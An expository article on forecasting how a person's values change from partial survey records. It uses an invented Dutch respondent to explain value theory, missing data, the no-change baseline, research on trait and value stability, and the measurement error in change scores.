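# Forecasting how a person's values change from partial records

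## Values, records and three kinds of prediction

Value drift is any change over time in what a person or group considers important, whatever the cause and whether or not it is an improvement. Psychologists and survey researchers study it by asking people the same questions at different dates and comparing the answers. Forecasting it means using a person's record up to one date, which is nearly always incomplete, to estimate what they will consider important at a later date. Researchers have long used statistical models for this, and more recently language models.

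The example here is Hanna, an invented woman living in the Netherlands. In 2008, at 30, she reads 21 short descriptions of people and marks how much each person is like her. In 2020, at 42, she does it again. The first time, she ticks "don't know" for the person who wants a strong state that can defend its citizens, and the second time, she declines to answer about the person who keeps up family and religious customs. That leaves 19 descriptions with an answer at both ages.

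Her questionnaire is a real one, the Human Values Scale, which the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed for the European Social Survey. The survey has run every two years since 2002. GESIS, a German institute that documents survey scales, gives the wording and the scoring. The six possible answers run from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and researchers usually number them so that 6 marks the greatest importance.

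### Values, traits, attitudes and preferences

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. How a person ranks these goals matters as much as the goals themselves, because almost everyone thinks safety and adventure are both good, but people differ in which they choose when the two conflict. At 30, Hanna gives a 5 to a value item describing a woman who "looks for adventures and likes to take risks".

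A personality trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel and act in a certain way. The New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study, a long-running national survey, measures the trait of conscientiousness partly by asking people how accurately "Get chores done right away" describes them. Values and traits can share their content. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, use kindness as their example: a person can hold kindness important as a goal, and a person can tend to behave kindly, and somebody may well have one without much of the other. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, adds a difference in use. People cite their values to justify what they did, whereas a trait at most explains it. ("I'm just disorganised" is not much of a defence.)

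Most trait research uses five broad dimensions, known as the Big Five. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025) lists them as openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety and low mood). Openness to experience is a trait that is easy to confuse with openness to change, which is a group of values.

An attitude is a judgment of a particular thing. For example, the European Social Survey asks people how far they agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. More than 35,000 people answered that item and the value scale in 2002–3. Schwartz reports in *Basic Human Values* that agreement correlated positively with hedonism and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature) and negatively with conformity and tradition. Attitudes are therefore evidence of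 values, but one attitude can express several values at once and is also affected by the news.

Finally, a preference ranks concrete options in a given setting. For example, Hanna might prefer freelance work at higher pay to a permanent post. *Personality Traits and Career Role Enactment* treats preferences as the result of general dispositions interacting with a specific social context. Taking on a mortgage could change Hanna's preference without changing her values.

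These distinctions affect what we can infer from a change in the record. A widely used older measure sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they choose for their country, including fighting rising prices. Schwartz cites an experiment in which replacing that goal with creating more jobs substantially changed the number of people in each category. The jobs version produced more materialists than the prices version when unemployment was high, and fewer when inflation was high. Someone tracking these results over time could therefore mistake an effect of inflation for a change in values.

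### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so one action can often serve both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle can be summarised by two axes, whose ends are four higher-order groups of values.

| Group | Basic values in it | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | conservation |
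| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | self-enhancement |

Hedonism, the tenth value, falls between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz found it closer to openness in about three quarters of more than 200 samples, and researchers usually score it as part of openness. Conservation here means order, self-restraint and resistance to change, while protecting the environment belongs to universalism, across the circle from power.

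Researchers have found this structure in samples from 67 countries. People in different places rank the values differently, but much the same values conflict or are compatible. This helps forecasters because a few answers constrain the rest. For example, someone who scores high on stimulation probably does not score high on tradition. The structure may also help predict change. Steinert reviews studies in which neighbouring values rose and opposing values fell when one value gained importance. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues split the ten values into 19 but kept the circular structure.

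Because values are priorities, researchers score them relative to one another. Hanna's two stimulation items at 30 average 4.5, and her average over everything she answered is 4.2, so her centred score is +0.3. At 42 the stimulation items average 3.0 against the same overall 4.2, which gives −1.2, so stimulation has dropped in her ranking. If she had instead marked every description one step closer to herself at 42, all her raw scores would have risen by a point. Her centred scores would have stayed the same, as they should, because no value would have become more important relative to the others.

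### Panels and cross-sections

A panel is a survey that re-interviews the same people, and each round of interviews is a wave. Hanna's two questionnaires would make a panel of two waves. The Dutch LISS panel, an internet survey of households drawn from the population register, comes closest to her case. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 LISS members through seven waves from 2008 to 2020.

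The European Social Survey is a repeated cross-section, meaning that new people answer the same questions in each round. It can show that the Dutch as a whole came to care more about security between two rounds, but not which people changed. If Hanna moves toward security and her neighbour moves away from it by the same amount, the national average stays the same even though both have changed.

A single cross-section offers even less. Gvirtz and colleagues compared the values of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who took an online quiz that matched them with Star Wars characters. Researchers can use such data to compare 30-year-olds with 42-year-olds, but the older group also grew up in different years, so they can't separate the effects of ageing and generation from one round of answers.

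### How a record comes to have holes

Some gaps come from a study's design. The LISS panel used an older list of values by Milton Rokeach instead of Schwartz's own items. Leijen and colleagues could reconstruct nine of the ten basic values from that list, though stimulation rests on one item, "an exciting life". Tradition is absent, so there is no record of how those 1,599 people scored on it in 2008.

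A survey can also change its questions midway. The European Social Survey replaced its 21 value items with 20 shorter ones from the round of 2025–26. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025), in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*, warn that old and new scores are not directly comparable. In their trial interviews, Ukrainian refugees in Germany, some of whom felt that the war had changed their personalities, asked whether to answer as the person they had been before it or the person they were today. The older introduction had not specified a time, so respondents had to choose one themselves. The team added the word "now" to the instructions.

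Records also have gaps where a person refused to answer or said "don't know", as Hanna did twice. GESIS counted both as missing in its own analyses, reasoning that they express neither approval nor disapproval. The time between waves is missing too. The value waves in LISS came one to three years apart, while Hanna's record has only two waves, with a twelve-year gap between them. If her interest in adventure collapsed at 33 and had half recovered by 42, the record would show only a moderate fall.

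People also leave. LISS had value answers from 6,700 people in 2008, and the 1,599 who answered in all seven waves are 24 percent of them. For the New Zealand study, Satherley, Milojev and colleagues (2015), in *Demographic and Psychological Predictors of Panel Attrition*, sorted 6,385 first-wave respondents by what they did over four years:

- 3,088 answered every wave;
- 1,733 came and went;
- 1,065 never answered again, without saying why;
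- 499 formally withdrew.

By 2021, according to *Thinking twice*, the study had kept 33.5 percent of its 2009 members.

Letters, posts, interviews and past choices can fill some of the gaps in a survey record. *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives* looks for Schwartz's values in people's accounts of their own lives. Suppose Hanna wrote online about a climbing trip at 33 and about her daughter's school at 39. Both posts are evidence about her values, but someone has to translate them into scores. She also wrote them when she had something to tell, not in answer to a fixed question on a fixed date.

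### Why it matters whether the gaps are random

Statisticians classify gaps in records by their cause. If the post loses one questionnaire in fifty, the answers are missing completely at random. They resemble the rest, so the analyst loses only precision. If young people move house and drop out of contact, the gaps depend on age, which is on file. If those who left resemble those of the same age who stayed, the analyst can give the remaining young people more weight. This case is, confusingly, called missing at random. The hard case is missing not at random, where the chance of a gap depends on the unseen answer itself, even after accounting for everything on file. For example, Hanna might skip the wave at 42 because she has come to care about her career and no longer wants to give up an evening to researchers.

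Gaps in real survey records are related to people's values. In New Zealand, each extra point on the survey's self-enhancement scale was associated with 13 to 16 percent higher odds of withdrawing, disappearing or answering intermittently, rather than answering every time, after controlling for age, education and many other factors. Lake and colleagues found a similar pattern in Australia. Of the 7,453 people who completed their values survey in 2017, 2,875 completed it again in 2019. Those who did were older, placed more value on following rules and caring for others, and placed less on stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power.

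These comparisons use answers that people gave before leaving the panel, so an analyst can adjust for differences in those answers, but not for how the leavers changed afterwards, because the panel has no later answers from them. If people who leave panels also change more, a forecast tested only on those who stayed will seem more accurate than it is, especially a forecast of "no change".

### Three prediction tasks

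Hanna's answer to an item at time $t$ is $y_t$, her answer to the same item $k$ years later is $y_{t+k}$, and everything on record about her up to and including time $t$ is $R_t$. Three tasks are easy to confuse.

- **Filling in:** estimate a missing $y_t$ from the rest of the record.
- **Predicting the later answer:** estimate $y_{t+k}$ from $R_t$ alone.
- **Predicting the change:** estimate $\Delta = y_{t+k} - y_t$, again from $R_t$ alone.

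All three apply to groups as well, with averages in place of one person's answers, and for groups a repeated cross-section is enough.

The predictor can be a regression, a rule of thumb or a language model. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can also answer a questionnaire as a described person might. Its training data ends at a date called the training cutoff. If a model with a 2024 cutoff "forecasts" Hanna's 2020 answers from her 2008 ones, it can draw on sixteen years of writing about Dutch life that no forecaster had in 2008.

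To test how well a model fills in missing answers, researchers hide each of Hanna's twenty answers from 2008 in turn and have the model predict it. Recovering sixteen would be a good result, but the model could achieve it by knowing only how values relate to one another at a single time, without knowing how a person's values change.

The simplest forecast of Hanna's later answers is that she will answer at 42 exactly as she did at 30. This is called the no-change baseline, or persistence. It gets 13 of her 19 paired answers exactly right, misses four by one step and misses two by two steps (adventure fell from 5 to 3, and living in secure surroundings rose from 3 to 5). Its average error is 0.42 of a step on a six-point scale. Because it always predicts $\Delta = 0$, it misses all six changes in her answers, though some of these may be noise rather than real changes in her values.

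A rival model predicts a one-step move on eight items. Hanna didn't move on four of them. On the other four she moved in the predicted direction, by one step on two items and by more than one on the other two. The model misses her two remaining moves. It gets 11 of 19 answers exactly right, fewer than persistence, and its average miss is 0.42 of a step, the same as persistence. Scoring the forecasts against her later answers would therefore rate persistence as equal or better, even though only the rival model gives any information about the direction of her changes.

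The two forecasts have the same average error because their total misses are equal, and they would still tie if the changes were scored instead. When $y_t$ is on record, a forecast of the later answer implies a forecast of the change, and subtracting $y_t$ from both the prediction and the outcome leaves the error the same. Only the standard of comparison changes. An error of 0.42 is small compared with the differences between people, but it may be as large as the typical change. A forecast of change therefore has to beat persistence, which predicts no change, and a high score on later answers doesn't establish that it does.

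When $y_t$ is missing, the tasks are hard to separate. Hanna ticked "don't know" about the strong state at 30 and gave it a 5 at 42. If a model fills the gap with a 4, her record shows a rise, but a 5 would show no rise, so the change on that item is partly the model's guess. The model might also use her answer at 42 to fill the gap. That is reasonable for completing an old dataset, but it invalidates a test of a forecast made from the 2008 record.

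## How personality and values change over adult life

Between 30 and 42, Hanna stopped caring much about adventure. Whether anyone could have forecast that in 2008 depends on how people usually change over twelve years of adult life. Psychologists measure that change in three ways, which can give very different impressions of the same data.

### Three measures of change

Rank-order stability is how well people keep their positions relative to one another between two waves of a study. It is measured as a correlation, where 1 means that relative positions stay the same and 0 means that earlier positions don't help predict later ones. Mean-level change is the rise or fall of a group's average over time. Individual differences in change are differences in how much and in which direction each person changes.

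Suppose four people answer one value item on a six-point scale, and their starting scores are 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| What happens | Scores at the second wave | Each person's change | Change in the average | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Everyone rises together | 3, 4, 5, 6 | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 1.00 |
| People move apart | 1, 3, 4, 6 | −1, 0, 0, +1 | 0 | 0.99 |
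| People change places | 3, 5, 2, 4 | +1, +2, −2, −1 | 0 | 0.00 |

If all four people rise by the same amount, the correlation is perfect, but the no-change baseline gets all four answers wrong. If they swap scores instead, all four have changed, but the average stays at 3.5 and a repeated cross-section shows no change. The measures aren't fully independent, because people can't change order without changing by different amounts, though they can change by different amounts and stay in order.

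Researchers usually report mean-level change in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. A rise of half an SD would move someone from the middle of a group to above about 69 percent of the group's original scores.

### Personality traits

Researchers have tracked personality traits in far more people than they have tracked values. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) pooled longitudinal studies published since 2005, covering 178,503 people for rank-order stability and 242,542 for mean-level change. Rank-order stability rose steeply through early life and levelled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further increase after age 25.

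Earlier syntheses found that personality traits kept becoming more stable for decades. They put the correlation between measurements about seven years apart at 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. A newer estimate suggests that stability levels off by about age 30. If that is right, a forecaster can be about as confident of a 30-year-old's future position relative to peers as of a 50-year-old's.

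The rank-order stability of personality may decline in old age. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, found in two representative panels that stability rises until midlife and then declines, and that changes in health account for the late decline. They add that an analysis that excludes people with missing later waves will underestimate or miss the decline, since those people are often the ones whose health has changed.

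Stability also depends on the time between measurements. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, tested 1,110 Mexican-origin adults in the United States up to six times over 12 years and found correlations between 0.66 and 0.80. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, compared the self-descriptions of 1,795 Americans at high-school age and 50 years later. The average correlation across ten traits was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. Correlations for individual traits ranged from 0.09 for impulsiveness to 0.34 for interest in culture.

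A correlation of 0.23 is low but informative. If scores follow a bell curve, someone above average at 16 has about a 57 percent chance of being above average at 66, compared with 50 percent if the early score had no predictive value. Fraley and Roberts had projected in 2005, from shorter studies, that stability from adolescence would level off near 0.20 instead of falling to zero. The 50-year result fits that projection and suggests that some lasting influence, such as genes or the kinds of settings a person keeps choosing, continues to move people back towards their earlier positions.

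The same 1,795 people changed a great deal, by an average of 0.63 SD per trait. They became calmer, tidier, more self-confident and more considerate. The largest rise was 1.64 SD, in mature personality, a scale of responsibility and persistence. People tend to become more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable with age, a pattern psychologists call the maturity principle. The questionnaire was shorter the second time, which could have caused some of the measured change, but adjusting for this left the average at 0.63 SD.

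*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent estimates of average change, from eight panels with 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Between the ages of 15 and 90, conscientiousness rises by 0.48 SD and agreeableness by 0.22 SD. Extraversion falls by 0.78 SD, openness to experience by 0.54 SD and neuroticism by 0.40 SD. Nobody was followed for all 75 years, so these totals combine estimates from people of different ages and depend partly on a model that allows for birth cohort and calendar year.

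Even the fall in extraversion averages about 0.01 SD a year over 75 years. Wright and colleagues also added up every yearly change regardless of direction, which gives conscientiousness a lifetime total of 1.91 SD, more than self-esteem or life satisfaction. These totals need caution because they also count random error in each year's estimate as change. The net figures don't have that problem, and they support the paper's main point that the Big Five changed about as much as most of the other characteristics in the panels, although 887 Americans who rated how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime put the Big Five among the most stable.

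The average trends don't hold for every group. In Atherton and colleagues' study of Mexican-origin adults, all five traits declined slightly, including conscientiousness and agreeableness, which the maturity principle predicts will rise. A forecaster who applied the German and Australian curves to that group would have predicted the wrong direction for both of those traits.

### What life events add

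If marriage, a first job or a bereavement reliably changed people, a forecaster who knew about the event could improve on the average curve. Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025), in *Life events and personality trait change*, looked for such effects in seven panels with 196,256 people. They compared each person's scores around the time of an event with the same person's scores at times unconnected with it, and used people who had not experienced the event to account for ordinary ageing. The table gives the effects they could establish in the first year after each event, in standard deviations (SD), with life satisfaction for comparison.

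| Event | Personality traits | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | openness −0.09 | +0.16 |
| Marriage | openness −0.05 | +0.22 |
| New job | conscientiousness +0.05, emotional stability +0.03, agreeableness +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Divorce | agreeableness +0.08 | none |
| Widowhood | extraversion −0.08 | −0.47 |
| Unemployment | none | −0.15 |
| Retirement | none | none |

The average effect on a trait was 0.05 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. No trait effect larger than 0.01 SD showed up more than two years after an event.

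Some of the personality changes came before the life event. Emotional stability was 0.11 SD lower in the year before a partner's death and 0.06 SD lower in the year before unemployment, and conscientiousness was 0.09 SD lower in the year before a divorce. Presumably, many widows and widowers had been living with a partner's illness. With unemployment and divorce, it is harder to tell whether the approaching event changed the person or a change in the person helped cause the event.

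An earlier synthesis found larger effects. *Life events and personality change* (Bühler et al., 2024) pooled 44 studies with 121,187 participants and reported, for example, that openness fell by 0.18 SD after marriage and conscientiousness rose by 0.15 SD after the start of a new relationship. Haehner and colleagues also found that openness fell after marriage, but by less than a third as much, and they found no rise in conscientiousness after the start of a new relationship. Their estimates deserve more weight because they had two to ten times as many people per event and used the same method in every panel, whereas few of the pooled studies had a comparison group.

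A forecaster in 2008 would also not have known whether Hanna would have a child, and even a correct guess would have changed the forecast of her openness only slightly.

### Values

Fewer panels have measured values for long enough to be useful here, and all those covering more than a decade are German or Dutch. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) analyses two German panels. The first follows peace activists and sympathisers recruited as schoolchildren in 1985 through teachers and campaigners. Of these, 242 rated ten values from 1999, when they were about 28, to 2017. The second is the Socio-Economic Panel, a representative household survey. The analysis covers 7,833 participants of similar birth years from about age 21 to 45, though most answered only two or three times.

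In both panels, conservation values became more important with age, self-enhancement values became less important, and self-transcendence rose a little. This fits the usual account of people turning from personal goals towards social ones. Openness to change dipped among the activists in their thirties but returned to its starting level by their mid-forties. In the general population, it fell through the twenties and thirties and then levelled off.

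The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The activists' openness dipped by 0.18 of a point on a nine-point scale, about 0.13 SD, and the panel first measured their values when they were about 28, so it can't show any earlier change. Openness in the general population fell by about 0.7 SD, but much of that drop came before the mid-thirties, and by 2016 the trend had turned slightly upward there as well.

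The panels also measured values differently. Openness covered pleasure, daringness and creativity in the activist panel, but travelling to see the world and fulfilling one's potential in the Socio-Economic Panel. The Socio-Economic Panel's conservation score is based on questions about having a happy partnership and children, so its rise between ages 21 and 45 may partly reflect people starting families rather than a growing attachment to order or tradition.

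Studies of openness to change may also conflict because it combines values that move in opposite directions. In 12 years of Dutch LISS data, Leijen and colleagues found that stimulation fell in every generation but the oldest, while self-direction, the wish to think and act independently, rose. A combined score can therefore fall, rise or stay flat depending on how many questions a survey devotes to each. Gvirtz and colleagues similarly warn that combining questions with different age patterns produces conflicting results. In their quiz data, single questions predicted a person's age better than the ten basic values or the four broad groups did.

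Leijen and colleagues found the most change in the youngest generation, born between 1980 and 1992. Over the 12 years, its members came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. Hedonism, achievement and conformity didn't change on average in any generation. Rank-order stability over the full period averaged 0.44. It was lowest in the youngest generation, at 0.34, and highest among people born between 1946 and 1964, at 0.47. Only 106 people in the sample belonged to the youngest generation, so its figures are the least certain.

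These correlations are well below those for traits. Part of the difference is measurement noise, since this panel measured stimulation and power with one question each. The order of values within one person was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.61 between a person's rankings of the nine values in 2008 and 2020.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, also used the LISS panel, but with a broader sample. They included all 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 who had answered at least once between 2008 and 2019, which reduced the risk that people who kept responding had skewed the results. Universalism rose by 0.021 SD a year at all ages, or about 0.23 SD over 11 years. Stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015 SD a year, mostly among younger adults. Benevolence and conformity rose slightly among younger adults and fell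 slightly among older ones, which the maturity principle doesn't predict.

The two Dutch teams agree on stimulation but not on self-direction, which did not change on average in the larger analysis. They used the same questionnaire but assigned some items to different values. Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" towards self-direction, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu counted it towards universalism. "A world of beauty" counted towards universalism in one study and stimulation in the other. Some of the apparent disagreement about how Dutch people's values change is therefore disagreement about which value each item measures.

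### Why age differences are weaker evidence

In both analyses, older people ranked universalism higher than younger people did, but Leijen and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mostly to age.

More data from the same panel can't by itself show whether the gap comes from ageing or generation, because a person's age is always the calendar year minus the year of birth. Anyone who was 50 in 2010 was born around 1960, so the data mix the effect of being 50 with the effect of being born in 1960. A model can separate the two only by assuming something about age, calendar year or birth year, for instance that calendar years matter only through economic growth and unemployment. If the gap comes from ageing, Hanna will grow more like the people who are now 60, but if it comes from generation, she may never resemble them, because they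 were already different when they were 42.

A single cross-section is weaker still, because it contains no observed change. Leijen and colleagues found no average decline in hedonism, the value placed on pleasure and comfort, within any generation over 12 years, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu found a slight rise. Earlier cross-sectional work had concluded that hedonism declines with age, and older Dutch people do value it less than younger ones. A forecaster who assumed from this gap that people become less hedonistic as they age would have wrongly predicted a decline.

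Gvirtz and colleagues found that older adults were more concerned with security than younger ones, which agrees with the Dutch panel, where security rose over time in three of the four generations. But their respondents were 27.5 years old on average, and some ages had as few as 25 people. Respondents had also chosen to take a Star Wars quiz, and 70-year-olds who do that may not be typical of their age group. The sample is more useful for comparing kinds of question than for predicting what a young respondent will care about later.

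### Do attitudes settle?

Sociologists have argued about whether changes in adults' attitudes last. On one view, people acquire settled dispositions early in life. The news or a bad day then shifts their survey answers temporarily, but the answers return to a fixed point. On the other view, known as active updating, experience changes people's attitudes, and the change lasts until something else changes them again.

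It takes three survey waves to distinguish a change of mind from variation around a fixed point, since both predict that a person's answers will differ between two waves. Suppose Hanna is asked how far she agrees, on a five-point scale, that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. She answers 2 and, some years later, 4. If her answers vary around a fixed point, both are equally good evidence of where it is, and the best guess for her third answer is near 3. If she has changed her mind, the first answer is out of date and the best guess is 4.

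Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this into a regression, in which $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a person's answers at three waves:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \phi\,[\beta y_2 + (1-\beta)\,y_1]$$

Here $\phi$ measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta$ is the share of the weight given to the second answer. If responses reflect only settled dispositions, $\beta$ is 0.5, because both answers count equally. If they reflect only updating, $\beta$ is 1, because the second answer already contains everything useful in the first. The test covered 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. Results varied by question but overall fitted settled dispositions better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among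 younger people and on questions about public behaviour and prominent issues.

Noisy answers bias the test towards settled dispositions. If Hanna has updated her view but ticks boxes carelessly, her first answer still helps to show roughly where she stands, so $\beta$ comes out below 1. Four years is also short. Few people marry, have a child and change careers in that time, so a four-year panel can easily miss a change that is slow or follows a rare event.

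Lersch (2023) addresses that second weakness in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* by using panels that ran for much longer. He argues that early experience leaves a lasting mark but that people can still change durably after transitions such as parenthood. The two positions are compatible if lasting changes are real but small compared with the fluctuation from wave to wave. A short panel will then show mostly fluctuation, while lasting changes will have time to build up in a long one.

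The Dutch value data allow a rough check. Leijen and colleagues report correlations that average 0.53 between neighbouring waves, which are one to three years apart. If people only fluctuated around fixed points, the length of the interval wouldn't matter, and the 12-year correlation would also be about 0.53. If each answer depended only on the one before it, the correlations would multiply along the six steps and leave about 0.02. The actual figure is 0.44. This rules out the simplest form of updating, in which every change is permanent, but is consistent with slow, lasting drift combined with a lot of noise.

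The two views imply different uses of the same record. If dispositions are settled, the best forecast averages all of a person's past answers and gives the latest one no special weight, even if it is surprising. The no-change baseline is then easy to improve on, because it uses only one answer. If people actively update, the latest answer is the best guide and older ones add little. Knowing which transitions lie ahead would help more, but Haehner and colleagues' results for traits suggest that even this would add little on average.

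### What a forecaster can use

A person's position relative to other people is the easiest thing to predict. The highest correlation between waves for traits in Atherton and colleagues' study was 0.80, which means that someone above average at one wave has about an 80 percent chance of being above average at the other. The Dutch correlation for values over 12 years was 0.44, which lowers the chance to about 65 percent.

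A strong average trend helps predict the direction of a person's change. Over the 50 years that Damian and colleagues studied, 58.7 percent of people rose in mature personality by more than measurement error could easily explain, and only 2 percent fell by that much. A forecast of "up" would have been right for nearly everyone who clearly changed. However, about 60 percent of people showed no clear change on any given one of the ten traits, so the same forecast would often have predicted a change that could not be detected.

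Individual departures from the trend are much harder to forecast. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that lasting differences between people accounted for 41 to 57 percent of the variation in value scores, depending on the value, and differences in people's personal trends accounted for 1 to 2 percent. The measured predictors, which included age, gender, birth cohort and the state of the economy, accounted for at most 6 percent. The remaining 40 to 53 percent was movement from wave to wave that followed no trend, some of it noise. Personal trends matter more over longer periods. In the 26-year German household panel, they explained about 5 percent of the variation in most values and 10 percent in conservation.

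Researchers have found few useful predictors of who changes. Age is the best of them, since young adults change most. Education seems to affect timing, because self-enhancement began to fall in the mid-twenties among Germans without a degree and about a decade later among graduates. Gender was of little help in the 50-year American study, or for most values in the Dutch panel. *Personality development beyond the mean* tested whether life events make people's changes more varied, and found mostly small effects or none. The exception was mental-health events, which increased the variation in all five traits. Knowing about such an event should make a forecaster less certain, but it doesn't show which way the person will change.

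In Leijen and colleagues' model, the stimulation score of a Dutch woman of Hanna's generation without higher education falls by an average of about 0.3 points over 12 years, on a seven-point scale. Hanna's score fell by 1.5 points on a six-point scale. A forecaster in 2008 could have predicted that her score would fall, but had no known way to tell her apart from the women whose interest in adventure barely changed.

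## Telling real change from unstable answers

Hanna rated adventure lower at 42, which may mean she cares less about it than she used to. But she may also have thought of climbing the first time and of her savings the second, or filled in the second questionnaire in a hurry and a bad mood. Someone forecasting value drift needs to know how much of the recorded change comes from circumstances like these.

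### Different answers minutes apart

Researchers can measure how unstable answers are by asking the same question twice in one survey, before anything relevant can have changed. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, did this in 53 surveys. Typically, respondents chose between two hypothetical political candidates, answered a few similar questions and then got the first one again. On average, 23 percent switched their answer, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had chosen at random. People don't seem to notice the repetition. In an earlier set of surveys with the same design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

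Some of this switching comes from inattention. People who spent about two seconds on a question answered essentially at random. Switching fell as people took longer, but levelled off at 22 percent after about ten seconds. People who said they had started the survey very preoccupied with worries about money, health or family switched 13 percentage points more often than those with nothing on their minds. Switching also depended on the question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53 percent changed their answer on a wordy seven-point scale about environmental regulation.

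The oldest respondents switched answers 11 points less often than the youngest, so some of the apparent change among young adults in the Dutch value panel may just be noisier answers.

Jenke and King attribute much of the remaining instability to randomness in how people choose. In eight experiments, they told respondents the odds, such as a three-in-four chance that one candidate would be better for them. About half still didn't consistently vote for the candidate with the better odds. But some of them may have been hedging on purpose, and someone who splits four votes three to one as a hedge could do the same next week, so inconsistent votes don't necessarily mean that a person's answers are unstable over time.

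### No settled view, or a vague question?

Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what unstable answers mean. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used repeated interviews with the same Americans, about two years apart. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 would have done so by chance. Answers from the first interview predicted those in the third just as accurately as answers from the second did. That is odd if people were gradually changing their minds, because the more recent answers should then have been better predictors.

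Converse explained this by suggesting that many people had no view at all. He proposed a "black and white" model in which some people never change and everyone else answers at random. If 6 people in 20 have fixed views and the other 14 choose a side at random each time, 7 of the 14 will choose the same side twice by chance, and adding the 6 gives the 13. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electrical power. It fitted other questions less well, and Converse supposed that on those a small third group had really changed sides. Later writers call the random answers non-attitudes.

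In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen argued instead that people have stable views that surveys measure poorly. He estimated how much error vague questions and answer categories introduce, and found that it accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in Converse's data.

Converse had anticipated the objection. He picked out people who had shown interest in an issue by bringing it up unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and their answers on that issue were much more stable. Because everyone had been asked the same questions, he argued, the wording couldn't be the whole problem. Jenke and King's results also count against the simplest version of Achen's reply, because rewording four questions to modern standards didn't significantly reduce switching.

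According to Zaller and Feldman (1992), panels with three and five waves suggest that almost all of the instability is random fluctuation. Both camps can accept that, but they differ over what a forecaster should do next. If Hanna has a stable view and the survey measures it badly, averaging many of her answers will get close to it. If she has no view, the average will move towards the middle of the scale, making her look like a moderate.

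### True scores and errors

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats every answer as a sum:

$$\text{observed score} = \text{true score} + \text{error}$$

The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores, so a reliability of 0.8 means that 80 percent of the variation between people is real and 20 percent is noise. Anything that repeats at every wave counts as part of the true score, even a misunderstanding. If Hanna always takes "adventure" to mean climbing, her answers can be perfectly reliable without measuring what the question was meant to measure.

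Suppose a value scale has a reliability of 0.8 at both waves, and people's true scores at the two waves correlate at 0.9. Error weakens the correlation we observe, an effect that Charles Spearman described in 1904 and called attenuation, as *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* recounts. The observed correlation is

$$0.9 \times \sqrt{0.8 \times 0.8} = 0.72.$$

So values that hardly changed look much less stable than they were. The problem is much worse for change scores, which researchers calculate by subtracting the first answer from the second. The table sets the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) at 1 for each wave.

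| | From true scores | From error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Second wave | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Change between waves | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Subtraction removes most of the real variation, because people's true scores are nearly the same both times. It removes none of the error. The two errors are unrelated, so their variances add up. The reliability of the change score is therefore 0.16/0.56, or about 0.29. When both waves have the same variance, a general formula gives the same result from the reliability and the observed correlation:

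$$\frac{0.8 - 0.72}{1 - 0.72} \approx 0.29$$

A good questionnaire has produced a poor measure of who changed. Even exact figures for how much each person's values had really changed would have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.29}$, or about 0.54, with the recorded changes, so no forecast of real change can be expected to do better.

The Dutch value panel is probably in a similar position. If all the movement between neighbouring waves were noise, the reliability of a single wave would equal the correlation between them, 0.53. Given the 12-year correlation of 0.44, the reliability of 12-year change would be about 0.16 and the limit about 0.40. Some of that movement was presumably real, so the true limit should be higher.

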